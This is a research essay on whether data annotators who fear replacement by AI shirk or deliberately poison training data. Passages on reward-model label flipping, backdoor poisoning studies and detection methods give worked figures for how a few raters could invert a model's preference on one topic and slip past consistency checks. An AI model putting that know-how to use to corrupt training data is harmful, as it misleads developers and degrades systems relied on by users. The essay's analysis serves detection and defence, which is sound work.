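Many annotators don't know what their work is for. One who had labelled satellite images still wondered what the client did with them. This can lower effort, since people tend to do less when a task seems pointless, as in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment. It also makes sabotage harder, because someone who doesn't know what a system will do can't tell which mistakes would protect her job.

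### What the pay experiments found

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, tested whether higher pay improves work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked people to put traffic-camera images in chronological order and varied the pay per set of images, up to 10 cents. People who were paid more per set sorted more sets, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others.

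This makes sense if the worker gets the same 10 cents for a right or a wrong answer. A higher rate then gives workers more reason to finish another set, but no more reason to check the last one. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, Mason and Watts found that the payment scheme mattered more than the amount. Participants did better work for less money when they were paid per completed puzzle instead of per word.

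In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) paid workers bonuses for accuracy. The bonuses improved some kinds of work, including proofreading, as long as they were large enough. The exact quality required to earn one mattered less. On other tasks, bonuses made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that a bonus only works if people can do the task better by trying harder. For example, a rater who doesn't know enough medicine to judge an answer about drug interactions won't judge it much better by spending another minute on it.

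They also found that workers who received a flat payment still believed the client might reject bad work. This threat already gave people some reason to be careful, which may be why adding a bonus sometimes achieves less than theory predicts.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had workers answer questions about a website's content under more than a dozen financial or social incentive schemes. Most schemes had weak effects. Workers were most accurate when they had a financial incentive and also had to think about how other people would answer, as they do under payment rules that score workers against their peers.

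None of these experiments involved workers who feared for their jobs, but they suggest how such workers might respond to a bonus. Suppose a copywriter would lose $20,000 if an AI system took over her work, and her accurate labels would raise the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. Accurate work then costs her $20 in expected income, so a $5 bonus won't persuade her. If she is one of hundreds of annotators and her labels raise the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, the expected loss is 20 cents, which the bonus easily covers. On a large project, a small bonus could therefore persuade people who are only protecting their income. Anyone who kept submitting bad work would probably be angry, opposed to the project on principle, or unable to do better.

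Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, warn that relying on money can backfire. (They cite Mason and Watts for the common view that higher pay improves quality, but that experiment found an effect only on quantity.) Their main psychological evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who were promised a reward made slightly worse drawings, and later spent less of their free time drawing, than children who got an unexpected reward or none. Santy and colleagues think that workers on data platforms similarly lose interest, that the platforms respond with more incentives and tighter control, and that workers look for shortcuts.

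The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Few people would draw boxes around traffic lights for fun, the way preschoolers draw, so pay has less enjoyment to displace. The argument fits skilled work better, where control may do more harm than money. One GlobalLogic rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she had enjoyed learning to judge a chatbot's accuracy and tone. Then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does different work every day and uses little of what she learned.

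### Annotators who let AI do the work

Asking a chatbot is an easy shortcut for annotators. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke data and an AI-text detector to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and others put the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and blocking copy and paste cut this roughly in half. But workers asked not to use AI also left more of the essential information out of their summaries.

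Models and habits have changed a lot since 2023, so those figures are mainly of historical interest. The 2026 captioning experiment by Almog and colleagues found lower rates of outside help, but that doesn't show AI use has fallen, because describing a picture in a few sentences is much easier than summarising a medical paper.

Contractors on OpenAI projects have been fired for using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on projects that can include more than 10,000 people. One said "tons" had been caught, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Their instructions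 forbid AI-detection software because it is unreliable.

One contractor who had used AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said they felt no joy in the work. That is shirking, and the contractor showed no sign of wanting to harm the system. Some annotators use AI because their employer tells them to. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI for GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's model, and move on.

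Annotators who copy a chatbot's answers can make the data worse even when the chatbot is more accurate than they are. Suppose three annotators label each item independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the company uses the majority answer. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, because the annotators usually make mistakes on different items. If all three copy the same answers from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 85% of the time. The company may also take their perfect agreement as a sign of quality.

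When an annotator has a chatbot write a demonstration, the company loses the knowledge it was paying for. A lawyer who does this may submit a competent model answer that leaves out whatever she knows and the chatbot doesn't. The effect is much like deliberately withholding that knowledge, even if she only wanted to finish early. The follow-up study by Veselovsky and others found that AI-assisted summaries were good but similar to one another, so training a model on them would expose it to fewer of the unusual phrasings and judgments that people produce. Over repeated rounds of training on AI output, models can lose rare cases altogether, which researchers call model collapse.

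### Raters who train automatic raters

The GlobalLogic raters are a closer example of workers training their own replacements. In 2023, Google began building a team of "super raters" that included writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors lost their jobs without warning. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises WIRED's report that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was training an AI system to take over the rating.

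It isn't clear that anyone officially told the raters they were training AI that might replace them. When Lauzon asked why he had lost his job, he heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Others worked it out from their tasks. A trainer on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that some tasks "were literally about rating AI tasks". In the survey, which also covered other companies, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% to replace other people's.

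These accounts give no figures for the accuracy of the ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell as the raters became suspicious. If it did, there could be several other explanations. Until late 2024, Google encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but it then encouraged them to rate whatever parts they understood. Raters were also under pressure to work faster. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes one who had to rush through material on chemotherapy while picturing someone with bladder cancer reading it. That gave her a good reason not to put false information in the answer, even though she had good reason to resent her employer.

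GlobalLogic's pay structure could have helped distinguish sabotage from low effort. The company paid its own super raters $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. The direct hires probably had more to lose from an automatic rater. If they had done worse than the subcontracted raters on the tasks that trained it, but not on other tasks, that would suggest sabotage. If the lower-paid raters had done worse on everything, low pay or poor training would be a more likely cause.

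Spoiling an automatic rater would also have taken coordination, since it could be trained on ratings from hundreds of people. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that GlobalLogic had silenced workers who discussed pay. Ricardo Levario, a task lead, said managers deleted posts about working conditions from internal channels after he circulated a union survey. Workers who can't safely discuss their pay would struggle to coordinate false ratings. The raters wanted better pay, and there is no sign that they planned any sabotage.

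### Telling sabotage from low effort

Low effort and sabotage should leave different patterns across many pieces of work, even when a single mistake looks the same.

| What to compare | If the worker is saving effort | If the worker is protecting her job |
|---|---|---|
| Types of mistake | More mistakes on slow or difficult items | Mistakes that make the system worse or make it look unready, even if they take extra effort |
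| Work before and after she learns its purpose | Little change | Quality drops on work that trains the replacement |
| Tasks that don't threaten her job | Just as careless | As good as before |

Carelessness also benefits a worker, because it saves her time. Her mistakes are therefore evidence of sabotage only if they would help her keep her job. For example, a rater who writes long, detailed criticisms of good AI answers saves no effort. She may be trying to make the system look unready, though she could also just be a harsh judge.

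One contractor in Cox's article, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to sabotage: choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In a passage that Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) quotes, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of output.

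Deliberate choices like these can push a rater's accuracy well below chance, which laziness is unlikely to do. A rater who picks between two replies at random chooses the better one half the time. If she could get 80% right by trying but always picks the reply she thinks is worse, she gets only 20% right. If she picks at random half the time and picks the reply she thinks is worse the other half, she would get 35% right. On 100 comparisons with known answers, random picking nearly always gives between 40 and 60 correct choices, so a score of 35 would be hard to explain by laziness alone. But she could also have misread the scale and thought a low score meant a good reply.

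The contractor's account is evidence that poisoning happens, but it is one anonymous person describing their own behaviour, with no ratings available to verify it. Cox also reports no fear of replacement. The contractor mentioned feeling guilty at first about this kind of work, which suggests a moral objection. A rater with that motive would probably sabotage any AI, including one that didn't threaten their job.

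Nobody appears to have compared annotators' accuracy before and after they learn that their work will train their replacement. A drop in accuracy wouldn't prove sabotage, because the Swedish layoff study found that workers on notice do less even when AI isn't replacing them. Researchers would also need a comparison group whose project is ending for an unrelated reason, such as a client running out of money. If both groups became equally careless, the likely cause would be losing the job rather than being replaced by AI.

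Accuracy can also fall when people try to make a good impression. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 annotators on the freelance platform Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. The best performers could come back for twice the pay. Some annotators knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew she would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI.

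Annotators in the second group switched to the AI's answer less often, in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, although they spent about 10% longer on their initial answers. They seem to have worried that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. They were working harder and wanted to be rehired, but an employer who saw only the drop in accuracy might have suspected laziness or resentment.

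Data companies could probably use records they already have to compare workers' scores on ordinary tasks with their scores on tasks that could help replace them. Telus scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks, and some raters on Google projects seem to have done both ordinary ratings and tasks that could train an automatic rater. The tasks may differ in difficulty, so a company would also need to compare workers who expect to be replaced with workers who don't. Suppose those who expect to be replaced score 90% on ordinary tasks and 82% on tasks that could help replace them, while the others score 90% and 87%. Difficulty would then explain about three points of the first group's eight-point drop, but not the other five.

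None of the companies has published such a comparison. *Bias in the Loop* provides the closest available evidence, and it points away from sabotage. The annotators who liked AI least were more accurate than the others, though they weren't necessarily worried about their jobs.

Fear of replacement could also make workers careless without leading them to sabotage the data. Someone who expects to lose the work next month may stop reading the instructions or start using a chatbot because she no longer sees the point of making an effort. Her mistakes would look like ordinary shirking in every row of the table except the one on learning the purpose of the work, since her work would get worse after she learned it. A company that looked only for deliberate errors would miss her bad data, even though the threat of replacement had caused it.

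## How much does bad feedback damage the trained system?

The contractor who admitted deliberately picking the worst response doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating similar output. That is probably right when bad labels are scattered at random, but a much smaller number can do more harm if they all concern one topic and err in the same direction.

### How labels become scores

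The standard formula for training a reward model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability, is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the score gap that best fits the labels, where p is the share of labels that favour A:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. It is positive if most labels favour A, zero if they split evenly and negative if most favour B.

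Suppose reply A grants a customer a hardship exception, reply B refuses it, and 80% of careful annotators prefer A.

| Labels on hardship cases | Share favouring A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 0.75 |
| 60% from people who invert their answers | 44% | −0.24 |

In the second row, A keeps 80% of its own labels and gains 20% of B's, so its share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The gap shrinks by almost half, but A still scores higher. The result is the same if two in five annotators guess without reading the replies. Guessing alone can't put B ahead, because the remaining careful annotators still favor A. But it wastes money, because the developer needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure which reply is better.

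In the third row, A's share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the reward model learns to score the refusal higher. The ranking reverses whenever people who invert their answers supply more than half of the labels, however strong the true preference is.

Workers could reverse a model's preference on one topic by inverting far less than half of the whole dataset. Suppose it has 50,000 labels, of which 500 concern hardship cases, and five specialists each supply 100 of those 500. Three of them could reverse the preference on hardship cases by inverting their 300 labels, or 0.6% of the total. Randomly flipping 20% of the dataset would invert 10,000 labels but leave the preference intact. A real reward model doesn't learn each topic separately, so the other 49,500 labels might partly correct the damage, though they would help more with general qualities such as clarity than with a rule specific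 to this company.

Annotators can skew feedback in the same direction without meaning to sabotage it. If tired annotators all pick the longer reply to save time, their mistakes won't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but don't report a measured effect. Annotators who have all just heard that their project is ending would be a natural group to study.

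### What random noise does in practice

Experiments generally show that models tolerate random noise. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model directly on 20,000 comparisons after flipping some of the labels. An AI judge decided whether the model's replies were more helpful than reference replies. On one dataset, the model won 84.5% of the time with no flips, 81.8% with 20% flipped and 79.6% with 40% flipped. A training formula designed for noisy labels raised that last figure to 82.1%. On another dataset, the model's win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5% at the highest noise level.

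*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which stayed close to their normal accuracy after random noise corrupted 25% of the labels. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions. That matters for expert work because companies pay specialists mainly for difficult questions.

However, a reward model can be badly damaged with little loss of accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on them. The average score gap between better and worse replies halved with 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. (In the example above, the gap would halve at 22%.) Yet with 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

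Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each request. The more labels were wrong, the less this improved the replies. With half the labels wrong, the picks were no better than random ones, as expected, since such labels contain no information. But the corrupted reward model's scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

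The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest winner or the closest calls. Swapping the clear cases left most of the signal intact, while swapping the close calls nearly destroyed it. This is a problem for developers because people naturally disagree most about close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement in real preference data is highest on complex or ambiguous prompts. An annotator who wanted to do damage could also swap close calls without looking obviously wrong.

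Two replies can be hard to rank even if they have little in common. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, a flipped label distorts training more when the two replies differ more in content. Two replies that handle a complaint in completely different ways but seem about equally good could therefore be especially risky to mislabel.

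The data in these experiments was also imperfect before any errors were added. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. The results therefore measure the effect of making ordinary data worse.

### Wrong answer keys

Some training uses an answer key instead of preferences. The system attempts a problem many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the key. Findings differ on how much errors in the key matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, and performance was measurably worse when 20–30% of the answers were wrong. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models performed about as well with up to 30% wrong answers as with none.

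*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer in the answer key does most harm if the system sometimes gives that answer, because training then rewards the mistake. If the wrong answer is so absurd that the system never gives it, no attempt earns a reward and the system learns nothing from that problem. This can't fully explain the disagreement, since the more optimistic experiment used the model's own most frequent wrong answers. But it suggests that a plausible error by an expert does more harm than random answers from someone who isn't trying.

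### How little deliberate poisoning takes

Most research on poisoning comes from computer security. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a request contains a particular phrase or topic. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator, and *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. *PoisonForge* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples.

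| Study | Bad data needed or used | Effect | Access beyond an ordinary rater's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% of comparisons to corrupt the reward model, about 5% to affect the final model | Harmful replies to requests with a secret phrase | Also writes the prompts |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% of preference pairs | Mentions of a chosen name rose by between 1 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model | Can rewrite prompts and replies |
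| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | Gibberish after a secret phrase | Can write whole documents |
| *PoisonForge* | 10 examples, 1% of the fine-tuning set | The attack worked 38.8% of the time on average | Supplies whole training examples |

All four attackers could do more than an ordinary rater, who chooses between two replies that someone else has selected. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can change only the label arguably the most realistic attacker. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in later training. They thought mislabelling 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, was probably impractical.

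Some workers have this kind of access. Katya wrote requests, ideal replies and rubrics for Mercor, spending several hours on each task. A person in her position could produce ten bad examples in about a week. Whether ten would be enough depends on how much other material the developer has on the same subject.

The attackers' aims also differ from those of a worker who wants to keep her job. A backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase leaves the system working well whenever the phrase is absent, so her employer could still replace her. She would gain more by making the system fail at an ordinary part of her work. Rando and Tramèr's attack on a single topic is closer to this, and it needed 3% of the data instead of 5%. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned models misbehaved only on the targeted tasks, and their scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point. A company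 that relied on general tests could miss the damage until it assigned those tasks to the system.

### Does more good data help?

Souly and colleagues found that a poisoning attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. An attack with 250 poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

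Good data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples that all contained the same name. On their own, these had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 similar but clean examples without the name, the model showed the unwanted behaviour in 72% of its replies to requests containing the name. They explain that when every example contains both the task and the name, training tends to link the behaviour to the task, but adding clean examples of the same task helps the model link it to the name instead.

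Something similar might happen at work if one person skews only a recognisable type of case while her coworkers label everything else correctly. Their good labels could make it easier for the system to learn that this type of case is different. This is speculative, since nobody has tested it with real annotators. Clarke and colleagues also found that poisoning still requires a minimum number of examples.

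Good data can still help despite these results. In the hardship example, additional honest labels on hardship cases would outweigh the inverted ones, but additional honest labels on other topics may achieve little.

Later training may also remove some of the damage. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that after models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of a planted bias, while models roughly ten to twenty times larger kept under 15%, though even those were tiny by current standards. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, models learned to favour the attacker's choice on nearly all of those pairs, but only partly carried this over to new replies. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

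### Clumsy demonstrations

A system that learns from demonstrations imitates them, including any wasted movements. Robotics provides the clearest measurements, because researchers can count how often a trained robot succeeds. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations by six people at three levels of skill. Researchers still use it to study data of uneven quality.

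In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on different selections from robomimic, including 300 demonstrations of a task called "square". All of these demonstrations succeeded, so they differ in how well people did the task.

| Demonstrations used | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|
| All 300 | 79.7% |
| 75 chosen at random | 62.5% |
| The 75 shortest, 60 of them by more skilled operators | 63.0% |
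| 75 chosen for variety, 51 of them by less skilled operators | 41.7% |

The selection dominated by less skilled operators did much worse than a random one, while the selection dominated by skilled operators did hardly any better than random. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because two other selections with identical numbers of demonstrations from each skill level had success rates of 47% and 58%. The skilled operators' short demonstrations may have covered too few situations, though the experiment didn't test this.

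Using all the demonstrations worked better than using any selection of 75, and no selection of any size was significantly better than the full set. Clumsy demonstrations therefore seem worth keeping if they add to good ones, and harmful mainly if they replace them. A worker who sandbags by submitting slow, awkward demonstrations would do limited damage on a team of willing colleagues, but could do much more if she were their main source.

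Automatic scores can help choose demonstrations, but they are easy to misread. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that ranking demonstrations by a measure of movement improved learning from non-experts. Xu and colleagues show that this score ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. Because shorter ones rank higher, the score could penalise an expert who slows down for a good reason, such as checking a fragile part. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based only on movement miss structural defects that make robots perform worse. A worker who skips an important step could therefore still score well by moving smoothly and quickly.

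Volunteers cause different problems. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) describes crowdsourced demonstrations in which people sometimes played with the robot instead of doing the task. They meant no harm, but a system that imitates everything they did will learn from the playing too.

### Why missing exceptions may cost most

Other annotators can outvote a wrong label, but they can't correct for a case missing from the data. Nishimori and colleagues' proof that training can succeed despite noisy labels assumes that every possible pair of outputs has some chance of appearing. That assumption fails when workers withhold cases, and collecting more of the same records doesn't restore it.

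Suppose a company gets 10,000 fee complaints a month, and 2% of the customers qualify for a hardship exception. The only agent who understands the exception settles those cases by phone, so the logs contain only the other 9,800. An assistant trained on the logs learns to apply the ordinary rule. It may get every case right when the company tests it on other logged cases, because those include no hardship cases either. Once in use, it wrongly refuses 200 customers a month.

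Nothing in the logs is false, so a reviewer who checks each entry will find no mistakes. The failures are also consistent, so a customer who needs the exception will get the same refusal every time. If the assistant made 200 random errors instead, a customer who asked again would probably get the right answer.

No published experiment appears to have measured the damage done when workers withhold what they know, so the case for treating withholding as the most damaging behaviour rests on reasoning. The damage may often be small. A modern model's training data already covers many standard exceptions, so the model may apply them without a demonstration, though the data can't include an unwritten rule at one company. If customers complain on the first day, the company can add the missing rule and end the damage. The damage is greatest where failures are expensive and slow to surface. For example,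 a lawyer might leave a rare but serious problem out of a rubric for reviewing contracts, and the system may have approved thousands of contracts by the time a court case reveals the gap.

### What a coordinated minority can do

In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to their data to steer a system. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2023. They studied users of online platforms, such as freelancers who post their CVs, and found that even a very small group can have a large influence.

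The reason is much the same as in the hardship example. Suppose a group supplies a share α of all the data and puts an unusual feature, such as a rare phrase, in every example. If the feature appears by chance in a share ξ of everyone else's data, the group supplies

α / (α + (1 − α)ξ)

of all the examples that contain it. A group with 1% of the data, using a feature found in 0.1% of other people's, supplies 91% of those examples. It can largely decide what the system learns about the feature, though it has little influence on anything else. Raters usually can't add features to the items they judge, but they could agree to invert their answers on a type of case that is already rare.

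Skewing the data can take fewer people than withholding common knowledge, because withholding fails if even one colleague shares what they know. If ten support agents label the system's replies to angry customers, six who reverse their labels can outvote the other four.

Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that achieved its goal almost 100% of the time on its own sometimes dropped to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) is a later theoretical paper that covers larger numbers of groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a group can expect to achieve if it knows only part of what the others are planning. Annotators spread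 across several subcontractors would have this kind of partial knowledge. If one team marked every refusal as correct while another marked every exception as correct, they might cancel each other out, even though both wanted the system to fail.

Free-riding is a long-standing problem for collective action. Every annotator on a project benefits if the system fails, including those who took no risk, so each would prefer that others do the sabotage. Quitting together and data strikes, in which people stop contributing data, have the same problem. Free-riding may matter less in a small team of specialists, where three people may be enough to succeed and probably know each other.

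## Can deliberate underperformance or poisoning be detected?

Three specialists who invert their labels could teach a system to refuse every hardship case, so a developer would want to find them before training starts. The simplest way is to give annotators some questions whose answers the developer already knows. Without known answers, the developer can compare annotators with each other, study how they work, or wait for the trained system to make errors and trace them to particular labels. All these methods are better at finding bad data than at showing that someone supplied it deliberately.

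### Questions with known answers

Gold questions work well when every item has a right answer, but careful people often disagree about which of two replies is better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gold question for preference data needs a clear answer and has to look like the other items. A "wrong" answer isn't evidence of poor work if careful annotators would split evenly on the question. The question also has to blend in because annotators who recognise a test can be careful only on that item.

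They find suitable questions by taking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's preference matched the human label in more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these realistic questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks that tell people which option to pick.

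Annotators who know about the test may do just enough to pass it. If their effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the number of gold questions, n, grew. When annotators adjust their effort to the test, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that workers can also undermine gold questions by colluding, because a company has only a limited set of them.

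Clear questions also miss the annotator who inverts only the close calls, which did the most damage in Wu's label-swapping experiment.

A company could instead have an expert check a sample of each person's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that, on three of four preference datasets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell a fully careful person from one who sometimes guesses. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could mean checking a few hundred every week. A company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling, but their labels would need checking too.

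Their cheaper alternative is to show annotators some items twice. If an annotator is careful on a share η of items, and δ measures how unstable even her careful answers are, she gives the same answer both times with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator agrees with herself 95% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of items agrees with herself 86% of the time. Measuring self-agreement therefore identifies guessers even when nobody knows the right answers. It doesn't identify saboteurs, because someone who always picks the worse reply is perfectly consistent.

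### Comparing annotators with each other

If several people label the same items, a company can estimate the right answers and each person's error rates together. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that she gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge whether the same 20 customers qualify for a hardship exception, and nobody knows the truth.

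| Ana | Ben | Cara | Customers | Majority answer | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 8 | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |

The estimation runs in a loop:

1. Treat the majority answer as true for now. Ten customers then qualify and ten don't.
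2. Fill in the confusion matrices. Ana and Ben each say yes to 9 of the 10 customers who qualify and no to 9 of the 10 who don't. Cara is right about only 2 in each group.
3. Use the matrices to work out each customer's answer again. For the customer in the third row, the three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 if the customer qualifies and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 if not. Since half of all customers qualify, the chance that this one does is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%. The majority was probably wrong.
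4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

After the second round, Cara's estimated accuracy drops from 20% to 4% and then approaches zero, while Ana's and Ben's stay at about 90%. The method now treats Cara's answers as inverted, so whenever Ana and Ben disagree, it chooses the opposite of her answer.

If Cara had guessed instead, her answer would be equally likely whether or not the customer qualified. Both products in step 3 would then be 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, and the chance would be 50%. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this difference into a score. They call an annotator a spammer if her answers don't depend on the truth. If α is the share of qualifying customers she labels yes and β is the share of the others she labels no, her score is

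(α + β − 1)².

A score near zero indicates a spammer. Ana and Ben score 0.64, while someone who guesses or always answers yes scores 0. Cara scores 1, the same as a perfect annotator, because reversing her answers makes them all correct.

A saboteur can avoid this by being less consistent. Inverting a random half of her answers would make her look like a guesser. If she inverted her answers only on hardship cases, and those were a small share of her work, her matrix would look nearly perfect because it averages over everything she labels. The company could estimate a separate matrix for each topic, but it would need enough overlapping labels on each one.

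The method also relies on most annotators being honest. The 20 customers' labels would fit just as well if Cara were always right and the other two usually wrong. The loop favours one explanation over the other only because it starts from a majority vote. If three of five specialists inverted their labels, the method would probably treat the two honest ones as the inverters.

The calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, which is why *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes colluding annotators as a particularly difficult case. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method that looks for them in the statistical relationships between pairs of annotators' answers. But people who copy the same chatbot also make the same mistakes, so unusually high agreement doesn't prove collusion.

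A few trusted judgments can make up for a dishonest majority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that a developer who rates a small number of items can find nearly the best ones even if most raters are unreliable or working together, as long as some raters share the developer's standards. In the hardship example, a manager who looked up a handful of cases might learn which specialists to believe. (Some payment rules also use overlapping labels, to reward honest answers.)

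### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have a similar problem when someone may be faking memory loss or deafness. One tool is the forced-choice test, which offers two answers to each question and asks people to guess if they don't know. Someone who really can't remember should get about half right. A person who scores much lower probably knew the answers and avoided them.

An annotator who guesses on 50 pairwise comparisons with known answers has about a 1.6% chance of getting 17 or fewer right. An annotator who scores that low is therefore unlikely to be guessing. But she may have misread the scale, so the company should ask her before accusing her.

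A score of 25 doesn't establish sabotage, because the worker could be honest but unable to judge the material, or clicking at random to save time. A saboteur who can get 80% right but reverses half of her answers will score 50% on average. She would have to reverse about three quarters of them for the test to have even a 50% chance of catching her.

Many people who fake an impairment mix right and wrong answers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the below-chance test catches 40% to 60% of people who fake and clears about 95% of genuine cases. Around 45% to 50% of the fakers try to score at chance. Bigler (2014) emphasizes in *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* that scores between chance and normal are also hard to interpret.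 Most annotators who do poor work probably score in that range.

Orthey and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate mixing. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers about 60% of the time, while true guessers switch about 50% of the time. The researchers asked 73 students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and compared them with simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, counting the switches gave an AUC of 0.69. (AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random guilty case as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.)

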